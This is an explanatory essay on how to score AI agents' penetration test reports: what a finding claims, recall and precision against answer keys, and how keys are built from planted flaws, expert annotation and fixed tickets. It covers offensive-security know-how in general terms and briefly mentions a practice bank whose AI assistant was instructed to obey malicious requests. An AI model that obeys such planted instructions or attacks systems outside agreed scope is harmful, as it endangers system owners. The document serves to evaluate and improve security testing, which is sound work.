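# Evaluating AI-written penetration test reports for completeness and accuracy

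## What a penetration test report claims and how its claims are counted

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses, or vulnerabilities, before a criminal does. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes assessors who mimic real-world attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. The testers then report the vulnerabilities they found, and the owner uses the report to decide what to repair. AI agents, which are language models that run tools in a loop to carry out a task, now run these tests and write the reports. Somebody has to judge whether a report includes the vulnerabilities that matter and whether those it lists are real.

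### Scope, permission and access

Without permission, a penetration test would be a crime. Under NIST's guidance, testers work from "rules of engagement", a document that authorises acts the organisation's policies usually forbid, such as breaking into a server. If part of the system sits on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. The UK government's guidance page *Vulnerability and penetration testing* requires explicit consent from a supplier before anyone reviews its software as part of a test.

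The two sides also agree on the scope, which sets what the testers may attack and how. In the UK, the *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) rulebook for approved testing firms, requires the firm and the customer to agree on the system, the threats to counter, the component technologies and the types of test. The report must list which machines were in scope and which were out. An evaluator also needs that list, to avoid counting vulnerabilities on an out-of-scope server as ones the tester missed.

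Testers also differ in the access they have. In a white-box test they can read the target's source code, while in a black-box test they have only what the system shows from outside. Gray-box tests fall somewhere between. NIST also distinguishes outsiders, who may start with only a range of network addresses, from insiders, who start behind the firewall with roughly the access of an ordinary employee. A tester with the source code and an employee's password has a much easier job than one with neither, so comparing two reports on the same target means little without knowing what access each tester had.

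A vulnerability scan is cheaper and shallower than a penetration test. The scanner identifies the software on each machine, compares it with a database of known vulnerabilities and lists the matches. NIST warns that scanners can have a high rate of false alarms and that they mostly catch "surface" vulnerabilities, which exist independently of any others. A penetration tester also attacks the system. A successful attack confirms that the vulnerability exists, and the tester can also chain several weaknesses that a scanner would individually rate as low risk into a much more serious attack.

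The security industry uses the term "penetration testing" loosely. Knowles, Baron and McGarr noted in *Penetration testing market survey* that in practice it covers various other labels, including vulnerability assessment. A report titled "penetration test" is therefore weak evidence that anyone tried to attack the system.

### What belongs in the report

At a minimum, NIST says, a report should describe the vulnerabilities, rate their risk, and explain how to reduce it. OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide*, a handbook for testers of web applications maintained by volunteers and security professionals, goes into more detail. In its last stable release, version 4.2, the chapter OWASP's *Reporting* suggests opening with the scope, the limitations (such as lack of time or missing credentials) and the dates, followed by an executive summary for managers, findings for technical staff, and appendices.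 OWASP offers this structure as a suggestion for consultancy work, not a rule. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Reporting* page also divides the report into two main parts for different audiences, and NCSC requires a summary for non-technical readers that includes the highest level of impact the testers achieved.

Readers also draw conclusions from what a report leaves out. If a report on an online shop doesn't mention the payment page, most managers will assume the page is fine, though the testers may never have looked at it. OWASP's remedy is an appendix with a checklist of every test the team conducted, which lets readers tell "tested, nothing found" from "not tested". Its sample disclaimer also warns that there is "no guarantee that all possible security issues have been identified", which is one reason completeness is hard to judge from the report alone.

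The OWASP chapter also warns that the quality of the testing is "completely irrelevant if the client can't understand your findings". This is sound advice for a human consultant, but it is a bit awkward to apply when evaluating AI-written reports, because a language model can describe a nonexistent vulnerability just as clearly as a real one.

### One finding, six claims

The unit of a report is the finding, which is one claimed vulnerability with its description, evidence, severity and proposed fix. Suppose a web shop has a page where customers search their past orders, and a report on the shop contains this finding: "SQL injection in the order search, critical. The page inserts the search text directly into a database query. A crafted search returned other customers' orders. Use parameterised queries." Programs use SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database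 commands where the program expects ordinary input, and the database runs them.

That is a few lines of text, and it holds at least six claims that could each be wrong:

1. The weakness exists.
2. It is here, in the order search, and not in the product search next to it.
3. An attacker can exploit it.
4. The cause is the unfiltered search text.
5. It is critical.
6. Parameterised queries, which keep user input apart from the database commands, will fix it.

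The third claim calls for a proof of concept, meaning steps or code that demonstrate the vulnerability on the target. If a second person can follow the steps and see another customer's orders, that result supports all of the first three claims. NCSC tells testers to positively confirm a vulnerability wherever they can, but this isn't always possible. The testing company Beyond Cloud tells customers in its service description, *IT Health Check* (2021), that it won't attempt exploitation where that would put a live system or its data at undue risk. It then rates the vulnerability on the information it has and acknowledges a higher chance of a false alarm. A finding without a proof of concept is therefore unproven, but it may still be true.

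A claim about the root cause needs separate evidence, because a tester can retrieve other people's orders and still be wrong about why the attack worked. The root cause is the defect in code or configuration that makes the vulnerability possible. (NIST uses the term more broadly, for organisational failings such as slow patching or poor training.) A black-box tester, who has never seen the code, can only infer the cause from how the page behaves. If the inference is wrong, the recommended fix will repair the wrong thing.

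Many reports rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10. OWASP treats a CVSS score as optional unless the client requires one, and accepts labels from "informational" to "critical" as long as the report explains them. The right score depends on the setting. NIST gives the example of a file server that a scanner rates as a moderate risk because it sends passwords unencrypted. If the organisation only uses the server to give public files to anonymous visitors, there are no passwords to steal, and the real risk may be considerably lower. So a finding can correctly identify and locate a weakness but get its severity wrong, which can lead the repair team to fix the wrong problem first.

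The claim about the fix usually has the least evidence when the report is delivered, because nobody has applied the fix yet. NIST's procedure is to try the fix on a test system, install it, and then verify it, for instance by repeating the original test. An evaluator who reads only the report can judge little more than whether the advice is reasonable.

Most scoring of AI-written reports is based on the first two claims, that a vulnerability exists and where it is. This is a defensible starting point, but it lets a finding earn full credit even if its cause is wrong, its severity is inflated and its fix is useless.

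### How agents came to write reports, and why flags do not grade them

In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026. They consider this period the field's entire history because capable enough large language models (LLMs) only appeared at the end of 2022. A bare LLM returns one answer to one prompt, while an agent works in a loop in which the model reads a tool's output, then picks and runs the next command. This suits penetration testing, which is mostly a matter of trying something, reading the result and trying something else. The same model can then write up the results.

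*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small student project by Ho at Stanford, gives an example of such an assignment. Each agent got the address of a target, rules of engagement and thirty minutes. The prompt called for a final report with proof of exploitation for every confirmed finding: the exact command or request, a short extract of the output, the affected service, the impact and the remedy. A report that followed these instructions would make most of the six claims.

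Many benchmarks score these agents without using a report. They use the format of "capture the flag", a hacking exercise in which the organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful break-in can reach it. The agent submits the string and a program checks it. This method takes few resources, is repeatable and needs no judge, and an agent can't pass by writing well.

Capturing a flag in the invented shop's customer database proves that an agent broke in, but the client ordered a list of weaknesses. If the flag determines the score, an agent that reaches it through the order search gets full marks even if its report is one line long, or names the wrong page and adds twenty vulnerabilities that do not exist. An agent that finds nine other vulnerabilities but misses the one in the order search gets zero.

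Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, extend the complaint to other tests with a single predefined goal, such as running one's own commands on the target or reproducing a known exploit. They accept that these tests measure bounded skills well, but the tests leave out the open-ended part of the work, in which the agent must explore a target with many possible weaknesses and decide what to pursue. Five of the six researchers work at the security company Ethiack and so have a stake in how such agents are scored, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Nie and colleagues conclude from the literature that success at the final task does not show whether an agent used its evidence faithfully, stayed within scope or avoided making things up. Conde and colleagues propose scoring the agent's findings instead.

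### Counting findings

Evaluators score findings by comparing them with an answer key, which is their written list of vulnerabilities known to exist in the target. The ground truth is the set of all vulnerabilities that exist there, whether or not anyone knows about them. Papers often call the answer key "ground truth", which can mislead readers because the key only approximates it.

The evaluator compares each finding in the report with the answer key. A finding is a match if it describes the same vulnerability as an entry in the key, and a duplicate if the report already has a match for that vulnerability. A finding that fits no entry is an unmatched finding, which may be false, or real but missing from the key. Evaluators can use the type of weakness to help sort findings. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of these types, which include SQL injection. Sharing a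 type is not enough for a match, since one shop can have SQL injection on two different pages. The evaluator may be a person, but Ho, as well as Conde and colleagues, used an LLM judge for the comparison, which is a large language model that grades or matches another system's output.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from the general theory of detection:

- A true positive is a finding that describes a real vulnerability.
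- A false positive is a finding that describes a vulnerability which does not exist.
- A false negative is a real vulnerability that the report leaves out.

There is no useful count of true negatives, because nobody can list all the vulnerabilities that a shop does not have. An ordinary "percentage correct" is therefore out of reach, and evaluators use two fractions instead:

recall = matched entries ÷ all entries in the answer key

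precision = true findings ÷ all findings, with duplicates set aside

Recall is the usual measure of completeness, and precision is the usual measure of accuracy for a whole report. In Ho's pilot, four models each attacked two targets, whose answer keys had 11 and 10 entries. Together the models matched 28 of a possible 84 entries, a recall of 33.3%. Single runs ranged from 0 of 11 to 8 of 10. Eight runs are too few to rank the models, and Ho does not rank them.

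Two of the models had very low precision because few of the many snippets they reported matched. Ho adds, however, that the extraction step could split reports into too many findings, so some of the low precision may come from that step rather than from the models. The score therefore depends on what the evaluator chooses to count as one finding.

### Two reports on one shop

The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. The evaluators have an answer key of 10 vulnerabilities in the invented shop: 2 critical, 3 high, 3 medium and 2 low. How to obtain such a key is a separate problem. Two agents test the shop. One produces Report A, which is long and polished and has 12 findings, and the other produces Report B, which is terse and has 5.

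| | Answer key | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, matched | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| High, matched | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium, matched | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Low, matched | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **All matches** | **10** | **6** | **4** |
| Duplicates | – | 1 | 0 |
| Unmatched findings | – | 5 | 1 |
| **All findings** | – | **12** | **5** |

Report A matches 6 of the 10 entries, so its recall is 60%. It has 11 findings excluding the duplicate, so its precision is 6/11, or 54.5%. Counting the duplicate as an error would lower its precision to 50%. Report B has a recall of 4/10, or 40%, and a precision of 4/5, or 80%. Both precision figures assume that every unmatched finding is false, which nobody has checked yet.

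So A is more complete and B is more accurate. Evaluators who want a single number often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 57.1% for A and 53.3% for B. A scores slightly higher even though it missed both critical vulnerabilities. These scores count all ten entries equally, and weighting them by severity would change the comparison.

An owner with one developer and one free week would probably prefer B, because it includes both critical vulnerabilities and at most one finding that would waste the developer's time. But an owner who relies on B alone leaves six known vulnerabilities open, one of them high severity. A's five unmatched findings could be false alarms that each waste an afternoon, or real vulnerabilities that the evaluators missed. The owner has no answer key and sees only A's twelve well-written findings and B's five blunt ones.

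## Where the list of known vulnerabilities comes from

The evaluators of the invented web shop compared both reports with an answer key of ten vulnerabilities. Whoever wrote the key could list only the vulnerabilities they knew about, so the shop may have others. No procedure can settle how many, because a week of searching without finding an eleventh doesn't show that there isn't one.

A key can also list a vulnerability that does not exist, which makes a good report look incomplete, just as a missing entry can make a correct finding look false. The quality of a key therefore depends on how its compilers verified each entry and how hard anyone looked for other vulnerabilities. Most ways of building a key verify the entries fairly well but do badly at finding the rest.

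People who write an answer key also leave some vulnerabilities out on purpose. Conde and colleagues point out that writing the key sets the scope of the evaluation, for instance if its writers include only vulnerabilities above a chosen severity. Recall of 80% on a key of critical vulnerabilities is therefore not comparable to 80% on a key that also includes trivial ones.

### Practice applications and planted flaws

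The easiest targets to obtain are practice applications, which developers make insecure on purpose so that people can learn to attack websites. They often come with public documentation of their flaws, which can serve as a first draft of the answer key. The entries are fairly trustworthy because the developers put the flaws there themselves. But the list may be incomplete, since documentation written for teaching only has to cover good examples.

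In *Why Johnny Can’t Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) rejected existing test applications for their evaluation of web vulnerability scanners, which vendors were marketing as "point-and-click pentesting" tools. WebGoat and HacmeBank seemed to them more like teaching aids than realistic sites. Other test applications were so well known that vendors might have tuned their scanners to them. The researchers also rejected old versions of real open-source software, because they could not have measured what share of the vulnerabilities a scanner missed.

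So the researchers built their own target, WackoPicko, a working website where people upload photos, comment on them and buy high-quality copies. They planted sixteen vulnerabilities in it, ten open to any visitor and six that an attacker can exploit only after logging in. Some are textbook cases, such as an SQL injection in the login form. Others are flaws in the business logic, such as letting a customer apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until the order costs nothing. The site also has obstacles for automated tools, including a calendar in which every page links to the next day, so a scanner that follows every link would never finish.

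Doupé and colleagues ran eleven scanners on the site, eight commercial and three open source, and reset the site before each run. Each scanner ran once with only the address of the home page, once with a login as well, and once after a person had visited every vulnerable page by hand through the scanner. With the three runs combined, no scanner found more than six of the sixteen vulnerabilities. All eleven scanners missed the same eight vulnerabilities, including the coupon flaw. A group of students with average security skills found every vulnerability except one, which let anyone with the web address of a high-quality photo open it without an account.

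Because the researchers knew where every flaw was, they could also work out why a scanner had missed one. One SQL injection flaw was in the first name that users enter when they register, so a scanner that could not create an account could not reach it. The scanner NTOSpider logged in as administrator with the password "admin" but did not report the weak password, apparently because it did not detect that the login had worked.

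The false alarms also had traceable causes. Webinspect, another of the scanners, produced 215 to 317 of them per run, partly because it typed file names into forms, found the same names on the resulting page, and reported that the server was leaking them.

Some test suites plant safe code as well. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2023) describes suites for code scanners that pair examples of vulnerable code with examples of secure code. If a scanner reports a vulnerability in a secure example, the report is a false alarm, because the example was written to be secure. The paper argues that these suites often underspecify their assumptions and threat models, meaning who the attacker is and what they can already do. An administration page without a password might be harmless if only the administrator's own computer can reach it, but a serious vulnerability otherwise. If the suite was written for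 one situation and the scanner for the other, the "correct" answer is only the suite author's opinion.

### Why purpose-built targets have unplanned flaws

Planting flaws guarantees that they exist, but not that they are the only ones. To test scanners under realistic conditions, Doupé and colleagues had to write a site, WackoPicko, with registration, uploads, search, a shopping cart and an administration area. Any of that code could contain an unintended flaw, and so could the web server, programming language and database that the site runs on, which other people wrote. The researchers say they assumed that the language's handling of ordinary users' sessions had no vulnerabilities. This is reasonable for a test of scanners, but their miss rate covers only the sixteen planted flaws, and the total number of flaws in WackoPicko is still unknown.

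The target xben-090 is a more extreme case. It is a capture-the-flag exercise from a set of hacking challenges that the security company XBOW built to compare attack tools with human experts and then made public (XBOW, 2024). Conde and colleagues ignored the flag, treated the application as an ordinary penetration testing target, and ended up with 20 vulnerabilities in their key. They note that even simple challenges of this sort can contain vulnerabilities the designer never intended, since a designer has to make sure the route to the flag works but has little reason to secure everything else.

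Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One*, a blog post from the company where most of these researchers work, gives 18 as the number of validated vulnerabilities in xben-090 that flag-based scoring doesn't register. An agent probably needs two of the 20 vulnerabilities to reach the flag, so capturing it gives credit for those two and leaves 18 uncounted. Ethiack doesn't name the two, so this explanation is inferred from the difference between the numbers. The 18 could also be left over from an earlier version of the key, but that is less likely because the post gives both numbers within a few lines of each other. Under either explanation, the key contains 20 vulnerabilities, so 20 is the right denominator for recall.

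### Published vulnerabilities

Evaluators who want real mistakes instead of staged ones can install an old version of a real program that has a vulnerability registered in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). CVE is a public register of individual vulnerabilities in particular products, whereas CWE catalogues types of weakness. The evaluators' list of known vulnerabilities then includes one that somebody outside the evaluation reported.

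Conde and colleagues object that many targets based on CVEs contain only one relevant vulnerability, or a very constrained route to it. When the list of known vulnerabilities has one entry, recall is either 0% or 100%, which gives as little information about the rest of the program as a captured flag does. Doupé and colleagues made a similar objection to old open-source software sixteen years earlier.

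Publication is also weaker proof than it seems. EVMbench is a benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Smart contract security is a neighbouring field, but EVMbench's answer key is built the same way. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*, agents must find vulnerabilities that professional auditors had already documented, and the benchmark scores them on recall.

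The key lists 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells such audits, reviewed part of the key and concluded that at least four entries rated "high" severity describe attacks that do not work. According to one entry, an attacker can drain deposits by making the contract subtract a larger number from a smaller one. In older versions of the contract's programming language, the result wrapped around to an enormous number. The contract uses a newer version, which cancels the transaction instead.

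These are OpenZeppelin's judgements, and the company competes with the tools that EVMbench measures. But anyone can check the argument about subtraction by looking up how the language handles it. If OpenZeppelin is right, the benchmark penalises an agent that correctly leaves the attack out of its report and rewards one that makes the same mistake as the auditor. Four out of 120 is a small share, but it isn't a reliable error rate for the whole key because OpenZeppelin reviewed only the most recent audits.

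### Expert annotation and the 108-entry key

Security researchers can also write the answer key themselves by testing the target until they stop finding vulnerabilities. *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World*, a blog post (Conde, July 2026), describes three sources for a first draft: manual testing, agents' findings that a person has checked, and public information about a practice application. The Ethiack team began their own key with the vulnerabilities disclosed in each target's code repository, then extended and refined it through repeated test runs and manual analysis. They included roughly what a client would expect to read in a human tester's report.

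The result has 108 entries for three targets:

| Target | What it is | Entries | Version that fits the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| vuln-bank | Mock bank with documented flaws | 60 | July 2025, with hints removed |
| paygoat | Practice application with documented flaws | 28 | August 2025, before its "v2" |
| xben-090 | Single-flag challenge | 20 | Current version |
| **Total** | | **108** | |

The version matters because an agent that attacks the newest one may find real vulnerabilities in code that didn't exist when the researchers wrote the key. Conde and colleagues warn in their software's documentation that the key no longer fits the latest vuln-bank, whose developers have since added a payments module for merchants and a new programming interface. Its main program file grew from about 1,700 lines to about 2,500. The developers of paygoat added a section for business accounts.

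A key like this comes from far more searching than a list supplied with a practice application, and xben-090 shows how much that can add. Still, it guarantees only that competent people looked for a while, and its entries depend on who looked and with which tools. An agent whose findings helped extend the key has an advantage when the evaluators later measure its recall, because the key now includes whatever it found and the experts confirmed. Vulnerabilities that no person or agent noticed aren't in the key, so missing them doesn't lower anybody's score.

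This matters because Ethiack sells penetration testing, including its own AI agent, Hackian, which came first when the company ran it against competitors on these targets. Conde and colleagues kept Hackian out of their paper. In the blog post, Ethiack concedes that readers should distrust claims like "our agent wins on our benchmark" and invites them to rerun the test, since the targets and the key are public. That is a decent answer to the worry about cheating, but a rerun with the same key would reproduce any advantage that comes from how the company built it.

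### Confirmed tickets and the before-and-after check

Large companies already have a list of the real vulnerabilities they have fixed in their own software. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) turned such a list at Airbnb into an answer key. They object that the invented flaws and public CVEs in other benchmarks mostly cover generic problems. A company's own code tends to have distinctive mistakes, such as a missing permission check in a framework that only its engineers use.

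Their method depends on a simple fact about timing. If a change to the code fixed a vulnerability, then the vulnerability was there just before the change and gone just after it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the tickets, which are records in the company's tracking system. Each describes a confirmed vulnerability from Airbnb's bug bounty programme (which takes reports from outsiders), from an outside penetration testing firm, or from the company's own security engineers.
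2. Discard every ticket that has no link to a fix, and every ticket whose fix was not a change to application code.
3. Take a sample. Permission problems dominated the remaining tickets, so the researchers split the tickets into permission problems and everything else, and sampled proportionally from both groups. They admit that this choice was partly subjective.
4. Retrieve the code as it stood immediately before the developers merged the fix, and as it stood afterwards.
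5. Have an LLM judge read the ticket and check whether the vulnerability is detectable in each version. Keep the case only if the answer is a clear yes before and a clear no after.

For the invented shop, the ticket might describe the SQL injection in the order search. The old code pastes the search text into the database query, and the fixed code uses a parameterised query. The judge should answer yes for the old code and no for the fixed code, and the case then goes into the key. If the judge still reports the injection after the fix, the fix may have failed, the ticket may link to the wrong change, or the judge may be wrong. The researchers drop such cases as ambiguous without trying to find out which explanation is right.

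At Airbnb, 49 cases passed. In each one, the agent under test gets the pre-fix code and has to find the vulnerability without seeing the ticket.

The researchers also built a second set, in which the agent reviews the change that introduced the vulnerability, as a colleague would review new code, and can open other files in the project. Tickets record who fixed a problem but not which change caused it, so an LLM reads the fix, identifies the code patterns it removed, and searches the project's history for changes that introduced them. One of the two researchers then checks the change the LLM proposes by hand.

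They excluded vulnerabilities older than the recorded history, those from third-party software, and those whose fix rewrote so much code that nobody could trace the origin. They also excluded vulnerabilities caused by two changes, for example where one change added the faulty code but left it disabled and a later change enabled it. That left 40 cases. Both sets come from the same pool of tickets, so adding them to get 89 vulnerabilities would be a mistake.

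This method provides strong evidence that each entry is real. A person reported the vulnerability, the company confirmed it, a developer changed the code in response, and the LLM judge no longer detected it afterward. The judge is the weakest part of the method because Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri have not validated it against human labels at scale. They cite earlier audits of public datasets, which found that labels taken directly from fixes are often wrong. Their check is meant to filter out such errors, but nobody has measured how many it misses.

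The method is worse than expert annotation at identifying the other vulnerabilities in the code. Each case has exactly one entry, however many vulnerabilities the code contains. A vulnerability only becomes a ticket if somebody finds it, so the key omits flaws that every bounty hunter and engineer missed, which are arguably the ones a company would most like an AI agent to catch. The second step also removes problems that developers fixed outside the application code. If the shop's owner replaced a weak administrator password with a stronger one, the weak password would not be in the key, though any penetration tester would report it.

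Airbnb's work also differs from penetration testing in that its agents read source code and did not attack a running system. An evaluator could adapt the method to penetration testing by running the application with and without the fix and trying the proof of concept on each version. An attack that works before the fix and fails afterwards is better evidence than an LLM's reading of the code. Two benchmarks, BountyBench and CyberGym, already validate exploits this way, and Conde and colleagues praise them for it.

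### How specific an entry should be

Having established that a vulnerability exists, the authors of a key still have to describe it, and a bad description can spoil a good entry. Conde and colleagues warn about two opposite mistakes. The order search in the invented shop shows both of them:

- **Too generic:** "The shop is vulnerable to SQL injection."
- **Too specific:** "A logged-in customer who types a quotation mark into the order search box sees a database error and can then list other customers' orders."
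- **About right:** "The order search inserts the search text into a database query, so an attacker can read data belonging to other customers."

With the generic entry, an evaluator cannot tell whether a finding is about this vulnerability or another of the same type. An agent that reports an SQL injection in the product search, where there is none, might get credit for the one in the order search. With the overly specific entry, a strict evaluator may reject a correct finding because the agent used a different method from the one in the entry. For example, the agent might find the same flaw by editing the web address instead of typing in the search box, and prove it by measuring how long the database takes to answer, without ever seeing an error message.

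The better entry gives the location and the defect without specifying how to find it. In the software that accompanies the 108-entry key, each entry has a name, a description, and optionally a category and additional information. The LLM judge reads these fields when it compares the entry with a finding. An entry can also have a CVSS score, but the judge does not use it for matching.

Authors also have to decide how many entries to give one defect. WackoPicko's administration area loads whichever file is named in the web address, so an attacker can use it to run their own code or read the server's private files. Doupé and colleagues list these as two vulnerabilities, which makes sense for scanners that test for the two attacks separately. But both have the same root cause, and one repair would presumably fix them. Counting them as one would reduce WackoPicko's total from sixteen vulnerabilities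 to fifteen. With two entries, a tester who correctly describes the defect once could match one and miss the other.

### Targets that a model may have seen in training

Anyone can download vuln-bank, paygoat and xben-090, including companies that collect text to train language models. If a target, its list of flaws or a write-up of the solution was in the training data, an agent may recall the vulnerability instead of discovering it. Researchers call this contamination. The findings in the resulting report can still be true, but they are a less reliable guide to how the agent will perform on a target that no write-up describes, such as a client's private web shop.

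Even before language models, Doupé and colleagues suspected vendors of tuning scanners to famous test sites. A similar advantage is harder to rule out with a language model, because its training data may include material about those sites without anyone intending it, and outsiders can rarely inspect that data.

EVMbench draws mainly on public audits from 2024 and 2025. According to OpenZeppelin, the training data of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs to May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 to August 2025, so these models had probably seen many of the audit reports. EVMbench blocks web access during the test, so an agent can't look up answers, but it can still reproduce them from its training data. The benchmark's files also contain a marker string that lets developers filter them out of future training data, but this doesn't remove the original audit reports, which were public before the benchmark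 existed.

This is good evidence that models had the opportunity to memorise the answers, but OpenZeppelin did not measure how much their scores rose as a result. Conde and colleagues list contamination as a risk for public targets but did not measure it either.

Evaluators could estimate how much an agent benefits from having seen vulnerabilities in training by comparing its recall on those published before its model's training cutoff with its recall on later ones. But the later vulnerabilities might be harder. Running the same agent on a familiar target and a disguised copy would be a cleaner test, provided the disguise doesn't change the difficulty. Without such a comparison, an agent's score on a famous practice target is probably best read as an upper estimate of its score on an equally hard unfamiliar one.

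### What private and altered targets cost

The obvious protection is to use a target that has never been public, as Airbnb did with its own code and tickets. Outsiders therefore can't check any of the 40 or 49 cases, rerun the test, or see whether a "missed" vulnerability was fairly described. Another company can copy the procedure, but it will be measuring different vulnerabilities in different code, so a different result would not show that either company had made an error. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri present their figures as observations about one organisation's code. They also point out that security teams have tended to build such datasets in isolation, and that the method gets lost when the team moves on.

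Altering a public target takes less work. The Ethiack team did this to vuln-bank, though mainly to remove obvious hints that it is insecure. Their patch changes the name "Vulnerable Bank" to "Bank" and deletes lists of vulnerabilities from the code. It also removes instructions for the bank's AI support assistant to comply with malicious requests.

Conde and colleagues say that the patch leaves the actual vulnerabilities unchanged. That is easy to believe of the page titles but less obvious for the assistant, because a chatbot that is no longer instructed to obey attackers may well be harder to attack. Scores from the patched and unpatched versions are not comparable, so anyone who reports a result on vuln-bank has to say which version they used. The patch also disguises the application only weakly, because the patch is public too, and a model that has read about vuln-bank could still recognise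 the application from its features.

A public target can stop being reproducible even if nobody changes it. Conde and colleagues describe the XBOW challenges as frozen and recommend the current version of xben-090, but that challenge downloads other software whenever somebody installs it, and that software has moved. pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026), a post from a vendor in the same market, lists xben-090 among the challenges that no longer install as published, because the download address for an old version of Debian Linux has stopped working. Pointing the installer at Debian's archive fixes this with a one-line change.

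## Deciding whether a reported finding matches a known vulnerability

Suppose the invented web shop never checks whether a document belongs to the customer who asks for it. A customer can see somebody else's order by changing the order number in the web address, and somebody else's invoice by changing the invoice number on another page. One agent might report this as one vulnerability and another as two, so whoever writes the answer key has to choose a count before anyone can score either report.

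### What counts as one vulnerability

Counting by location gives two, because two pages leak documents. An agent can count this way without seeing the code, but a single defect in widely shared code can then account for most of the key's entries. If the missing check exposed 40 pages and each had its own entry, the shop's key would grow from ten entries to 49. A report that listed only those 40 pages would have a recall of 40/49, or 82%.

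Counting by root cause gives one vulnerability if both pages rely on the same faulty code, and two if a developer wrote the pages separately and forgot the check both times. A black-box tester can't tell these cases apart.

Counting by fix means counting the repairs the owner needs, which is roughly how the CVE register works. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), organisations that assign CVE numbers should consider whether two vulnerabilities are "independently fixable", which roughly means that a developer could repair one and leave the other open. If one error occurs only when another has occurred first, the two should count as one vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, had proposed the test of independent fixes to replace counting by vulnerability type. Under a related rule, quoted in the security company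 Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, several products affected by a vulnerability get a single CVE number if they share the vulnerable code, and should get separate numbers if they don't.

By this test, the shop has one vulnerability if both pages call the same function and two if each has its own code. The count is still uncertain, because a developer could protect two separately written pages with one check in front of the whole site.

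These difficulties are older than AI agents. In 2008 NIST gave six open-source programs to makers of static analysis tools, which look for flaws in code without running it, and tried to establish which of the reported weaknesses were real. Black concluded in *Problems Counting Weaknesses from Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE)* that "one weakness" has no well-defined meaning in most production code, and that only an eighth to a third of weaknesses are simple cases.

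Black (2011), in *Counting Bugs is Harder Than You Think*, describes a program that releases a piece of memory in two places and wrongly uses it afterwards in two others, with four paths from a release to a use. He asks whether the program has one bug, two or four. Earlier slides suggest taking the smaller of the number of starting points and the number of end points, which gives two, partly because the number of repairs is usually no higher than that. They also raise the question of whether to count the minimum number of repairs or the best ones. Location doesn't settle the count either, because a missing feature, such as login session expiry, has no obvious line of code.

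The choice changes recall even when the agent's findings stay the same. Suppose the missing check is one of the three high-severity entries in the shop's key, Report B identifies it on both pages, and Report A misses it. Suppose also that each finding can count toward only one entry.

| | Key has one entry for the check | Key has two entries for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Report B, one finding covering both pages | 4/10 = 40% | 4/11 = 36.4% |
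| Report B, one finding per page | 4/10 = 40%, plus a duplicate | 5/11 = 45.5% |
| Report A, no finding | 6/10 = 60% | 6/11 = 54.5% |

Presenting the same information as two findings instead of one raises Report B's recall by nine points if the key has two entries, but doesn't change it if the key has one. Report A leads Report B in every case, but the margin ranges from 9 to 20 points.

Counting by fix is probably the most useful for the shop's owner, because it matches the developer's work. It is a bit unfair to a black-box agent, which can't see how the code is organised. A workable compromise is one entry that lists every page known to be affected, with credit for a finding about any of them. However, a report that names only the order page then gets full credit, and a developer who follows it may leave the invoices exposed. Evaluators should choose a rule before they see the reports,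 or they could pick the one that favours their preferred agent.

### Splitting prose into findings

Once the key is ready, scoring takes four steps: split the report into findings, compare each finding with the key, resolve conflicts between the matches, and count the results. The first step can change precision more than anything the agent did.

Report B's finding on the order search describes an SQL injection, the data it exposed and the fix. A program that extracts findings might split it into two items. If the extra item still clearly describes the injection, it counts as a duplicate and doesn't affect precision. But if it is a fragment such as "the shop stores orders in an SQL database", it matches no known vulnerability and counts as a false finding. If each of B's four true findings produced one such fragment, the same report would have nine findings instead of five, and its precision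 would fall from 80% to 4/9, or 44.4%, which is below Report A's 54.5%.

Ho suspected over-splitting in the Stanford pilot and recommends human spot checks and a clearer report format. The opposite mistake, merging two vulnerabilities into one finding, lowers recall because the combined finding can earn only one credit.

Conde and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by collecting findings as separate items. Strix, a penetration testing tool, already produces such a list. Claude Code is a general-purpose coding agent, so the researchers told it to write one entry per finding, with a title, description, steps to reproduce it and time of discovery. This makes scoring easier, but the evaluators are grading a structured list, which may differ from the report a client would read.

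PentAGI, the third system tested, wrote an ordinary report at the end of each run. The researchers converted it with two LLM agents. The first agent extracted candidate findings, and the second checked whether the report supported each one. This check can catch a finding that the first agent invented or embellished. Because it covers candidates one at a time, it is less likely to reveal that the first agent skipped a paragraph or split one vulnerability into three accurate findings.

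PentAGI produced the most false positives of the three systems. Most of these may well be its own mistakes, but an extraction step that pulled too many findings from its reports would have the same effect. The published check of the scoring method covered how findings are matched to known vulnerabilities, but not how they are extracted from reports. Conde and colleagues describe the extraction tool in the accompanying software as an example script, and say users may need to adapt its instructions to the format and quality of their reports. Two evaluators who adapt it differently could get different precision from the same report.

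### Comparing findings and assigning credit

In the Ethiack method, an LLM judge compares every finding with every entry and gives a yes or no answer on whether they describe the same vulnerability. Report A's 12 findings and the shop's 10 entries would need 120 comparisons. The cost grows with the number of pairs, so Conde and colleagues considered only relatively small and cheap models for this job. The judge reads the finding's title, description and steps to reproduce, along with the text of the entry. Its instructions include a warning that the wording may differ between the two. The judge does not attack the target, so its answer doesn't show whether the steps work.

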